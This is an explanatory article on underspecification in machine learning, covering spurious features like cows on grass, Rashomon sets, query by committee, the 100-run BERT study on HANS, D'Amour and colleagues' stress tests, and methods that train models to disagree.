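# Underspecified training data and the training of disagreeing models to expose ambiguous generalization

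## How training data can leave a rule undecided

To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects example inputs, attaches the correct output (the label) to each, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The trained model follows one rule for turning inputs into outputs, called a hypothesis. Often, several hypotheses fit the examples. Underspecification occurs when the training data and procedure allow many hypotheses that do equally well on new examples of the same kind. Those hypotheses may still behave differently on other kinds of input, and the training results do not show which one the model has learned.

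Statisticians knew long before deep learning that the same data can fit more than one rule. This matters for AI safety because developers now train models on human judgements of which outputs are good, then rely on those models in situations that no judge looked at. If the judgements fit two different standards, developers would want to know before deploying the model. Since 2021, researchers have deliberately trained models to disagree so that such ambiguities show up early. It is still unclear whether this can work for something as loosely defined as a learned value.

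### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photos stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reduces its training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed the same failure in real photographs, with image classifiers that recognised cows on pasture but missed them on a beach. It also measured the effect using pictures from twenty fixed wildlife cameras, where error was 19% at locations the classifier had trained on and 41% at new ones.

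*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used a stricter version in which the animal and the background always go together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled photos, 500 of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand. One rule classifies the photos by the animal's shape and another by the background alone, and both label all 1,000 correctly. The developer has also kept back 200 photos from the same collection to measure held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data. Both rules score 100% on those too.

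Once the classifier is in use, 200 of the next 1,000 photos have the backgrounds swapped (100 cows on sand and 100 camels on grass). This kind of difference between training inputs and later inputs is called a distribution shift. The animal rule still gets every photo right, but the background rule gets only 800 right, or 80%. The two rules disagree on the 200 swapped photos, so their disagreement rate is 20%, which the developer can compute without any new labels. Because there are only two possible answers, one of the rules must be wrong wherever they differ, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. The developer can't tell from the disagreement alone which rule made the errors, but if a person labels a single photo of a cow in the desert "cow", that rules out the background rule.

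The rules disagree on one in five photos, so if the photos were chosen at random, the developer would need five labels on average to get an informative one. If only 1% of the photos had swapped backgrounds, the developer would need a hundred on average. In either case, one label is enough if the developer picks a photo on which the rules disagree.

The background in this example is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but is not what the label was meant to describe. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest an intuitive test, asking whether people expect the correlation to hold in the future as it did in the past. That expectation has to come from people, because nothing in the pixels shows that the grass is the wrong feature to use. For someone who wanted to classify habitats, the animal would be the spurious feature.

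The example is also an extreme case, called complete correlation, in which the intended and spurious features agree on every labelled example. If 10% of the training photos had shown swapped backgrounds, the background rule would have scored 90% and the animal rule 100%, and an ordinary held-out test would have exposed the background rule. Arjovsky and colleagues make use of weaker correlations that vary between sources of data. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photos and 90% of another's, the difference is a clue that grass does not make an animal a cow, but there is no such clue if the figure is 100% in both countries.

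Since the data cannot determine which rule the network learns, its inductive bias must. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture, pretraining or optimizer makes a learner favour some hypotheses that fit the data over others. Lee and colleagues report that standard training tends to settle on the most salient feature and leave the alternatives unexplored, which is known as simplicity bias. For example, a patch of green is presumably easier to learn than the outline of a cow.

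### The near-optimal set

More than two rules fit the training data. The data covered two of the four combinations of animal and background, and a rule can label the other two in four ways.

| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal shape | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| "Cow" only if shape and background both fit a cow | cow | camel | camel | camel |
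| "Camel" only if shape and background both fit a camel | cow | camel | cow | cow |

The label on the desert cow rules out the second and third rows, and choosing between the first and fourth takes another label, on a camel in a meadow. One label is therefore enough only if someone has already narrowed the field to two candidates. Each further combination that training doesn't cover doubles the number of rules that fit. Ten two-valued features have 1,024 possible combinations. If the features always move together in training, the data covers only two of these, and 2^1022 rules fit it perfectly.

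Lee and colleagues give the general definition. Let F be the set of hypotheses the model could embody, let p(x, y) be the distribution that supplies the training inputs and labels, and let L(f) be the risk of a hypothesis f, its average loss on that distribution. The near-optimal set at level ε is

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

for some small ε. Many authors call it the Rashomon set, for reasons that go back to 2001, and measure ε from the best available model instead of from zero. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, do so. The choice matters on noisy problems. If the best possible predictor of reoffending is wrong 30% of the time, no model at all has a risk below 1%, while plenty may lie within one percentage point of the best.

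A held-out test can't pick the right member of the set because it draws from the training distribution, where the members nearly always agree. If risk is the plain error rate, two members can disagree on at most 2ε of that distribution, since at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. For ε of 0.1%, that is two photos in a thousand. A very large held-out set might rank the two by a small difference in accuracy, but that difference would be measured on photos of cows in pastures. The two can still disagree on every photo of a cow in a desert, which the distribution never produces.

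*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any learning method. If two rules fit all the data, a learner receives the same data whichever rule is true, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Its expected error under at least one of the rules must therefore be at least half the rate at which the two rules disagree. For the photos with 20% swapped backgrounds, this means every learner has an expected error of at least 10% under at least one of the two rules. Adding a million photos of cows on grass would not lower that minimum.

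Their experiment shows the same thing in real networks. They composed images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit, and trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on 60,000 of them. The networks made no errors on held-out images. The experimenters then edited one digit at a time, which broke the link between colour and shape. The networks' outputs disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, as often as labels based purely on colour do.

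The near-optimal set of a real network is far too large to work with directly, so Lee and colleagues use unlabelled data to reduce it. They take a collection D of n unlabelled inputs and treat two near-optimal hypotheses as equivalent if they give the same answer on every input in D. This sorts an infinite set of functions into a finite number of groups, one for each pattern of answers, with at most 2^n groups for two-way classification.

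The drawback is that D now determines which ambiguities can appear. If D holds the 1,000 later photos, the four rules in the table fall into four separate groups. If D holds only cows on grass and camels on sand, all four fall into one group, and the ambiguity seems to disappear. A rule that goes wrong only on camels in snow stays in the same group as the animal rule until someone adds a photo of a camel in snow to D.

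### Version spaces and committees

The idea of keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, rather than picking one, dates back at least to 1982, when the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published an account of version spaces. A version space is the set of all hypotheses, within some fixed language, that agree with every example so far. Each new example rules out any hypotheses that contradict it. Mitchell's method stores only the most specific and most general hypotheses in the set, which are enough to determine the rest because the language orders hypotheses from specific to general.

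Suppose the language allows only statements joined by "and". After one cow on grass and one camel on sand, the most specific definition of a cow is "cow-shaped and on grass", and the most general ones are "cow-shaped" and "on grass". These three definitions make up the version space. A labelled photo of a cow in the desert then leaves only "cow-shaped". One extra label is enough here only because the language has no "or", which excludes the fourth rule in the table. This restriction is an explicit inductive bias. The method also needs clean labels, since one mislabelled photo can permanently eliminate the true rule.

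Ten years later Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, asked how a learner should choose its next question. Their setting has a "teacher", the true rule, and "students", which are models trained to imitate it. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train an even number of students, 2k of them, on the examples so far. Each student is a random draw from the version space.
2. Search for an input that k students classify as positive and the other k as negative.
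3. Ask the teacher for the label of that input.
4. Add the answer to the examples and train the whole committee again.

An even split is best because it maximizes the expected information in the teacher's answer. An input divides the version space into the hypotheses that answer yes and those that answer no. If the yes side takes up a fraction q of the volume, the expected information is −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q) bits. This is one bit for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and zero when all the hypotheses agree. Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a nontrivial model, so the committee's votes serve as an estimate. As the committee grows, each query comes closer to cutting the space in half.

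Seung and colleagues worked out the theory for two toy problems. In the high-low game, the teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1 and answers each query by saying whether it lies above or below the secret. Ten queries that each halve the interval of possible secrets shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original length, whereas ten random queries leave about a sixth of it on average. The other problem used perceptrons, simple units that take a weighted sum of their inputs and output its sign. In both problems, error falls exponentially with the number of committee queries, but only in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. Early in training, though, a committee of two perceptrons did hardly better than random examples. The search for queries also slows as the students improve, because the procedure screens random inputs until one splits the committee, and the wait grows as the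 inverse of the remaining error.

The proofs assume that some student can match the teacher exactly, that all weight settings are equally likely beforehand, and that training draws evenly from the version space. They also assume that the inputs the committee screens come from the same distribution as the inputs on which Seung and colleagues measure error. In the cow example, if the committee screens only cows on grass and camels on sand, its members will never disagree, so no input will be chosen as a query, even if half the members use the animal rule and half use the background rule.

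### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman had a different complaint, that his colleagues drew conclusions about nature from whichever model happened to fit. Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different equations with about the same minimum error. The name comes from the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a linear regression that may use five out of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. In the three such equations he gives as an illustration, the eighth variable is the only one that appears more than once. It appears in two of them, with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2.

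Breiman found similar behavior in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman suggested aggregation, which means training many competing models and combining their outputs. A group of models trained on the same task and then combined or compared is called an ensemble. Combining them often improves accuracy, and in a study of toxic chemicals that Breiman cites, it also made the results more stable. But a majority vote discards the dissenting votes, which would reveal an ambiguity. Breiman had little reason to mind, because the theory he was describing assumes that future cases come from the same distribution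 as past ones. He was also more concerned that different variables can appear important in equally good models than that those models might behave differently on new kinds of cases.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the effect to noise. When outcomes are partly random, as with ozone levels or criminal reoffending, no model can predict them very well and many perform about equally badly. Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker in problems such as image recognition, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That seems right when multiplicity comes from noise, but the cow photos contain no noise, and four rules still fit them perfectly because certain combinations never appeared. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which gave underspecification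 its name in deep learning, describes this kind of gap.

### What deep networks change

Mitchell could store the boundaries of his set, and the committee theory could draw evenly from its version space. The first approach is now more practical than ever for some simple models. Rudin points out that researchers can list every good sparse decision tree for a given dataset, which was not feasible on the computers Breiman had. Neither approach is possible for deep networks, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) treats a full listing as infeasible even for multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest networks in use. Researchers usually sample models instead, which *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes as trading completeness for scale. One method that takes little compute is to switch off random units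 in a single trained network (dropout). This produces many near-equivalent models, but they are all variations on what that network learned.

How models are sampled also affects how much they disagree. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on tables and small images, varying one source of randomness per pool. They counted how many networks in each pool performed nearly as well as the best one, and measured the share of inputs on which at least two of those networks disagreed. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks, but more disagreement among them, than varying the order of the data or the dropout pattern. A large collection of good models is therefore weak evidence that the collection covers the range of rules that fit the data.

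Retraining from scratch removes the dependence on a single network, but every run still uses the same architecture and optimizer, so the runs share much of the same inductive bias. Lee and colleagues note that simplicity bias persists in ensembles for this reason. If ten networks trained separately on the 1,000 photos all learn to classify by background, they will all label a cow in the desert as a camel, and their disagreement rate on the swapped photos will be zero.

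## Equally accurate models that behave differently, from 2019

Networks trained separately on the same data do not always learn the same rule. The early evidence for this came from small artificial tasks with deliberately incomplete training sets. Since 2019, researchers have also found it in models trained on ordinary data.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times, each time training it further on the same narrower task. BERT is a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text and released for others to adapt. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small output layer.

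The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from a large collection called MNLI. On 9,815 new pairs from MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the pairs. These results gave little reason to prefer one model over another.

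McCoy and colleagues then ran the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch shortcuts. In MNLI, the first sentence usually implies the second when the second reuses its words, so a model can do well just by looking for shared words. HANS includes pairs on which that shortcut fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". HANS has only two answers, implied or not implied, so guessing scores 50%.

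| Pairs on which the shared-word shortcut fails | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Sentence with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Sentence with a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Models within about one point of each other on MNLI were up to 72 points apart here. A model that scores 0% on the swapped sentences answers "implied" every time the words match. The best model scored only 66% on them, so it was clearly using some information about English word order but hadn't mastered it.

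The runs seem to fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group as using syntax on the shared-word pairs and the other as treating a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. It also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the groups are in separate regions of low training error, so the models differ by more than random variation around a single solution.

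McCoy and colleagues suggested that training had many equally good end points and that the random seed largely determined which one a run reached. They thought that a stronger inductive bias or training data with more kinds of sentences might help. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) followed up on the suggestion about data. They suspected that BERT could represent word order well enough, but that MNLI contained too few examples in which the answer depends on word order. They created more of these examples by rearranging sentences from MNLI.

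### Definition and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for the same pattern in image recognition, medicine, language and genomics. They call a pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model) underspecified if it could return many different predictors with near-optimal held-out performance. Underspecification is harmless if those predictors also behave alike in use. If they don't, the pipeline returns an arbitrary one, because it selects only for held-out performance.

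Their protocol for deep networks has four steps:

1. Train the same model several times, changing only something minor such as the random seed.
2. Check that the copies have nearly equal held-out accuracy.
3. Run every copy on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a behaviour that the application needs.
4. Look at how large the spread is, whether held-out accuracy predicts it, and whether the copies differ systematically or just by chance.

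They used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides ordinary held-out data into groups, such as skin types for a model that diagnoses skin conditions, and compares accuracy across them. The inputs come from the same distribution as before, but the test can reveal poor results in a small group that an overall average can hide.

A shifted test draws its inputs from a different distribution than the training data. For instance, an experimenter can pixelate the test photos or collect new ones with a type of camera that took none of the training photos.

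A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and compares the outputs. If swapping "a man" for "a woman" changes a score that shouldn't depend on gender, the test has identified the feature responsible. An average over shifted data usually can't identify that feature. Khanzadeh and colleagues later formalized the smallest test of this general kind for deciding between two given models.

All of these tests require someone to state in advance how the model should behave. D'Amour and colleagues consider it a major challenge to cover the possible failures well, particularly because they found that results on one stress test are often a poor guide to results on another.

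### An epidemic with two forecasts

One example in the study needs no neural network at all. The SIR model, a standard description of an epidemic, divides N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Its parameter β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

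dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Early in an epidemic almost everybody is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference, but they don't determine β or D separately.

Suppose that infections in a city of a million people grow at 0.1 per day, from 10 to about 200 in a month. A fit with β = 1.1 and D = 1 day and a fit with β = 0.15 and D = 20 days both give this growth rate and match the month's data almost perfectly. For an epidemic that starts from a few cases, the largest share of people infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). The product βD is 1.1 in the first fit and 3 in the second, so the forecasts peak at about 4,300 and 300,000 infected people.

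D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Changing the initial guess for D produced widely different forecasts. Two fits that matched the observations identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. A few more days of early data would hardly help, because cases on those days also grow at the rate β − 1/D. Epidemiologists address this with outside information, such as patient studies to estimate D and social contact data to estimate β.

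### Photographs, sentences and hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues could not write down the alternatives like this for deep networks, so they retrained the networks instead. The table gives their clearest numerical results. The photo classifiers are ResNet-50, a standard image network, and Big Transfer, a larger one pretrained on about 300 million images.

| Task | Models | Ordinary held-out data | Stress test |
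|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photos: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Photos, Big Transfer | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Scoring how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human scores: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with job statistics by gender: 0.3 to 0.7 |
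| Finding what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with job statistics by gender: 0.26 to 0.51 |

On the photo tasks, the larger and more accurate network was no safer, since its spread still grew roughly twentyfold when the contrast changed. D'Amour and colleagues also tested the models on ObjectNet, a collection of photos showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The ResNet-50 models' scores had a standard deviation of just 0.2 points, yet pairs of them disagreed on 51% of the photos, compared with 24.5% on ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. For Big Transfer, the disagreement rate rose from 9% to 25%. Some of this rise comes from the models making more mistakes, but the disagreement shows that similar scores on a shifted test don't guarantee similar behaviour.

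The sentence models came from five separate pretraining runs of BERT's large version, each fine-tuned 20 times. For every profession, the experimenters compared the score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the score for the same pair using "a man". They then measured the correlation between these gaps and the share of workers in each profession who are women. Models with a correlation near 0.7 relied heavily on gender, while those near 0.3 relied on it much less. Accuracy barely predicted this correlation, so a model could be accurate without strong stereotypes. On the pronoun task, models from the same pretraining run tended to cluster, so part of the difference between models arose before fine-tuning.

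The same 100-model design also reproduced the HANS result. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while HANS scores varied widely and were almost uncorrelated with MNLI accuracy (rank correlation of 0.07).

The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetics varied more on images from an unfamiliar camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four cameras used in training but differed noticeably in reliability on the fifth. Ten skin-condition models also varied in accuracy within some skin types, but this test only divided ordinary data by skin type, and results for small groups vary by chance. When the experimenters shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much chance could explain, only one of the four types stood out (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence.

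The hospital study used records from 703,782 patients to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, which are suited to sequences, using five random seeds for each of three designs. On ordinary data, the networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a normalized scale. The researchers then shifted the records to a different time of day and deleted blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both changes were meant to alter hospital routine more than the patient's physiology, though they don't separate the two perfectly. The networks' scores fell and varied more. In two networks that differed only in seed, the changes reversed many decisions, but mostly at different points in the patients' records for each network.

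In genomics, the group used a thousand linear models that differed in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers each one included. The models predicted eye pressure about equally well in British patients, but their accuracy varied far more in patients from other backgrounds. The models' rankings in the two populations were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.135).

### Luck or a different rule

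Some of the difference in test scores between training runs is luck, because a test set is finite and a model that happens to get the borderline cases right looks better than it is. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photos. The fully trained networks' test scores differed by up to 1.4 points. But when Jordan split the test photos in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

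Two photos illustrate why. About 36.2% of the networks classified one correctly, and 60.7% classified the other correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% actually did. Each network's result on a hard photo looked like an independent random draw, with odds that depended on the photo.

After correcting for this noise in 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary photos. On sketches of the same kinds of object it was 0.26 points, large enough that 50 runs would usually include two that differed by more than a point. Jordan found extra variation on every clearly shifted test set and could not explain it. The large version of BERT was an exception because its true accuracy varied widely even without a shift. After fine-tuning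 on a paraphrase task, it varied by about 2 points, ten times as much as the smaller version's.

The same reasoning supports the BERT result on HANS. If each of the 100 models had answered a thousand swapped sentences independently, with a 19% chance of being right each time, their scores would have had a standard deviation of a little over 1 point, but the actual standard deviation was 17 points. Each model's errors on these sentences were therefore correlated, as one would expect if the models followed different rules.

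Seed variation also matters for claims that a new model beats an old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual statistical comparison for medical imaging, and uses simulations to estimate how much stronger the evidence for such claims then has to be.

### Structural and underspecified failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model with good held-out accuracy might fail in use. In a structural failure, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the wrong feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things about the patient that no photo shows, so the ink carries extra information. Suppose the best rule that ignores the ink is right 85% of the time and the best rule that uses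 it is right 95% of the time. Any training procedure that works well will then produce a model that uses the ink, and every run will fail in the same way on patients without ink marks.

In an underspecified failure, a good predictor exists and does just as well in training, but nothing in the pipeline selects it. The cow photos are an example, so a developer could fix the fault without losing held-out accuracy.

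Variation between runs helps to tell these apart. If two models have the same held-out accuracy but one does much better on a stress test, the other didn't have to fail the test to reach that accuracy. This was true of swapped subjects and objects in the 100 BERT models, because the run that got 66% right was about as accurate on MNLI as the run that got none right.

A failure shared by every run can still come from underspecification. All 100 BERT models scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences. Misreading the passive voice is unlikely to help on MNLI, so this failure is probably also underspecified, even though every run generalized the same way. The runs shared an architecture, a training set and nearly all their starting weights. The models' behavior alone doesn't distinguish such a case from a structural failure.

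Removing a feature and retraining can show whether accuracy depends on that feature, even if every network relies on it equally. In preliminary work on the kidney data, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps, retrained, and got identical held-out performance, so the time stamps were not needed for accuracy. The experimenters had to know which feature to remove.

Many failures probably have more than one cause. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 models' accuracy by 56 points on average, while the standard deviation between them was 2.4 points. The spread shows that training didn't fully determine how the models handle pixelated images, but it doesn't show how much of the shared loss could be recovered by choosing a better rule among those that fit the training data. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates the problem. In most of their examples they changed only the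 random seed, whereas developers also choose an optimizer, a learning rate, a batch size and much else, any of which could favour a different rule.

They also warn against simply averaging the models. If some members of the near-optimal set generalize badly, the average may do worse in a new setting than one carefully chosen member.

### Measuring multiplicity in 2026

The models in these studies are small by current standards. BERT's large version has 340 million parameters. Some evidence suggests that larger language models differ less from run to run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. The models first became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster,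 and the smallest never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words and words that carry content than on common words such as "the". The study measured average similarity in predicting text, so it leaves open whether large models from different seeds would still behave differently on a test like HANS. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites other work in which some pretraining runs were clear outliers and models kept identifiable traces of their seed.

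Recent work has also separated several things that "many good models" can mean. Apicella and colleagues, whose pools of 100 networks the previous section described, distinguish three:

- Solution-space multiplicity is the number of near-optimal models.
- Predictive multiplicity is how far those models disagree on individual inputs.
- Decision-basis multiplicity is how far models that give the same answer rely on different parts of the input.

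They measured predictive multiplicity by ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which the near-optimal models disagree. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 50%, although average accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 86.8% in every pool. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it was generally below 20%. For decision-basis multiplicity, they estimated which input features mattered most to each model's predictions and counted the overlap between models. Changing the starting weights usually reduced the overlap more than changing the order of the data did, especially on tables of numbers. Comparing the models' outputs on ordinary data would miss such differences, as it would with the animal and background rules.

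Ambiguity is a much stricter measure than the disagreement rate between two models, because one differing prediction is enough to make an input ambiguous. As more models are added, ambiguity can rise but not fall. Two of the 100 BERT runs disagreed on 7% of MNLI sentence pairs on average, but for 28% of the pairs, some runs were right and others wrong.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use a conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority decision about one person. If 70 models would approve a loan and 30 would refuse it, the ratio is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5. They argue that the EU's AI Act expects companies to report how well a high-risk system performs for specific people, and that a high conflict ratio suggests a human should review the case.

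A company can't train every near-optimal model, so researchers tested how many it needs to train to find where such models disagree. They used small decision trees because every near-optimal tree can be listed for comparison. For a dataset about criminal reoffending, the list had more than two million trees, and for 52% of the people, at least two trees made different predictions. In a sample of 500 trees, the figure was 48%.

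Varying the training data exposed more disagreement than training more models. In one experiment on artificial data, half the test points lay in a region where the labels were random, so good models ought to split evenly there. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 examples, varying only the settings and seeds, and found far too little disagreement. Just 200 trees, each trained on its own random sample of 800 of those examples, came close to the expected amount. Results were similar with US census data on employment. Both experiments counted models as near-optimal if their accuracy was within ten points of the best, which leaves more room for disagreement than the one-point range of the BERT runs.

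Both 2026 studies used ordinary test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the HANS or ObjectNet results. Varying the training sample, as advised, shows how much the fitted rule depends on which examples the developer happened to collect. But it can't supply combinations that nobody collected, such as a cow on sand, which limits its usefulness under a shift.

*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a method for finding models that repeated runs miss, by deliberately searching for accurate networks whose interpretations differ as much as possible. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the search found three high-performing models beyond a baseline of ten ordinary runs. None of the genes that mattered most in these three models were among those that mattered in the ten. This result also concerns ordinary data, and it does not directly show how the models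 would behave on a new population of patients. The paper suggests a possible measure of underspecification, which is how quickly performance falls as the search repeatedly looks for a model unlike all the earlier ones. If performance holds up for many rounds, the pipeline is probably very underspecified.

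## Training models to disagree, from 2021

Retraining a network with a new random seed sometimes exposes an ambiguity, as it did with the 100 BERT models, but it can also produce the same rule every time. One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that rises when two models are too similar. At least one of the models then has to fit the labelled data differently to keep the total loss low. Researchers had already used such penalties to make ensembles harder to fool with slightly altered inputs. From 2021, researchers used the penalties to find rules that ordinary training misses, in response to evidence that all the members of an ordinary ensemble can rely on the same easy feature.

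### Why an ordinary ensemble can miss the ambiguity

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which many features predict the label but some are simpler than others. They defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if low values always mean one class and high values the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

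In one dataset, each example had one simple, single-cut feature and 49 five-band features, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict every label. After training networks on this data, the experimenters shuffled some of the features among the test examples so that they no longer matched the labels. The networks did no better than guessing when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all 49 others did not change their accuracy. The networks could learn the five-band features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the experimenters left the simple one out.

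The same thing happened with images. Each of 50,000 training images showed a handwritten digit above a small colour photo. In the first class, a zero appeared above a car, and in the second, a one appeared above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on only the digit. One of them, when trained on the photos alone, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

In another dataset, small networks relied on the simple feature even though it could predict only 95% of the labels and each of the complex features could predict them all. The networks got about 5% of the test examples wrong.

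This bias limits which ambiguities an ensemble can expose. When Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisier, so that it predicted 75% of labels, separately trained networks all relied on it and made mistakes on the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks scored 75%, no better than one network. When all the features were equally simple, networks with different random starting weights learned different features, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. An ordinary ensemble can therefore expose an ambiguity between two rules that are about equally easy to learn, but it may miss one between an easy rule and a hard one.

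These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers used semi-synthetic data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in ordinary data. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work on Transformers, the design behind current language models, where the bias is so strong that researchers can construct noisy datasets that Transformers fail to learn. The bias may be avoidable, though. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and photos and reports finding networks that do use the photo, by treating the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as the most important features.

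Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a kind of data compression. In their theory, a network learns whichever rule gives the shortest description of the training labels. The length of the description in bits is

cost = L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule itself, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label needed to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and costs 0.05 extra bits per label, while an animal rule takes 10,000 bits and costs none. The background rule is cheaper up to 180,000 examples, and the animal rule is cheaper after that. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched between features in the order that the theory predicted as the training set grew.

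D is the same for both rules when the correlation is complete, so the theory predicts that the network will keep the background rule no matter how many photos the developer adds.

### Penalizing similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained a collection of models in parallel and penalized pairs that depended on the input in the same way, as measured by their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its highest class score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If a model classifies photos of cows by their grass background, its input gradient has large values for the grass pixels and small values for the cow pixels.

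For two models g₁ and g₂ and an input h, the similarity is the dot product of their gradients:

δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

Suppose the input has two parts, background and animal. Two models that use only the background each have gradient (1, 0), so their similarity is 1. A model that uses only the animal has gradient (0, 1), so its similarity to either background model is 0. The training loss is the sum of all the models' classification losses, plus λ times the sum of the similarities between every pair of models at every training example. The developer sets λ to control how strongly similarity is penalized.

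This method doesn't need unlabelled data, such as a photo of a cow on sand, to make the models disagree. All the models have to give the right answers on the training examples, so their outputs match there. Close to a training example, a model's output changes according to its gradient, so the outputs of models with different gradients differ more as the input moves away from the training data.

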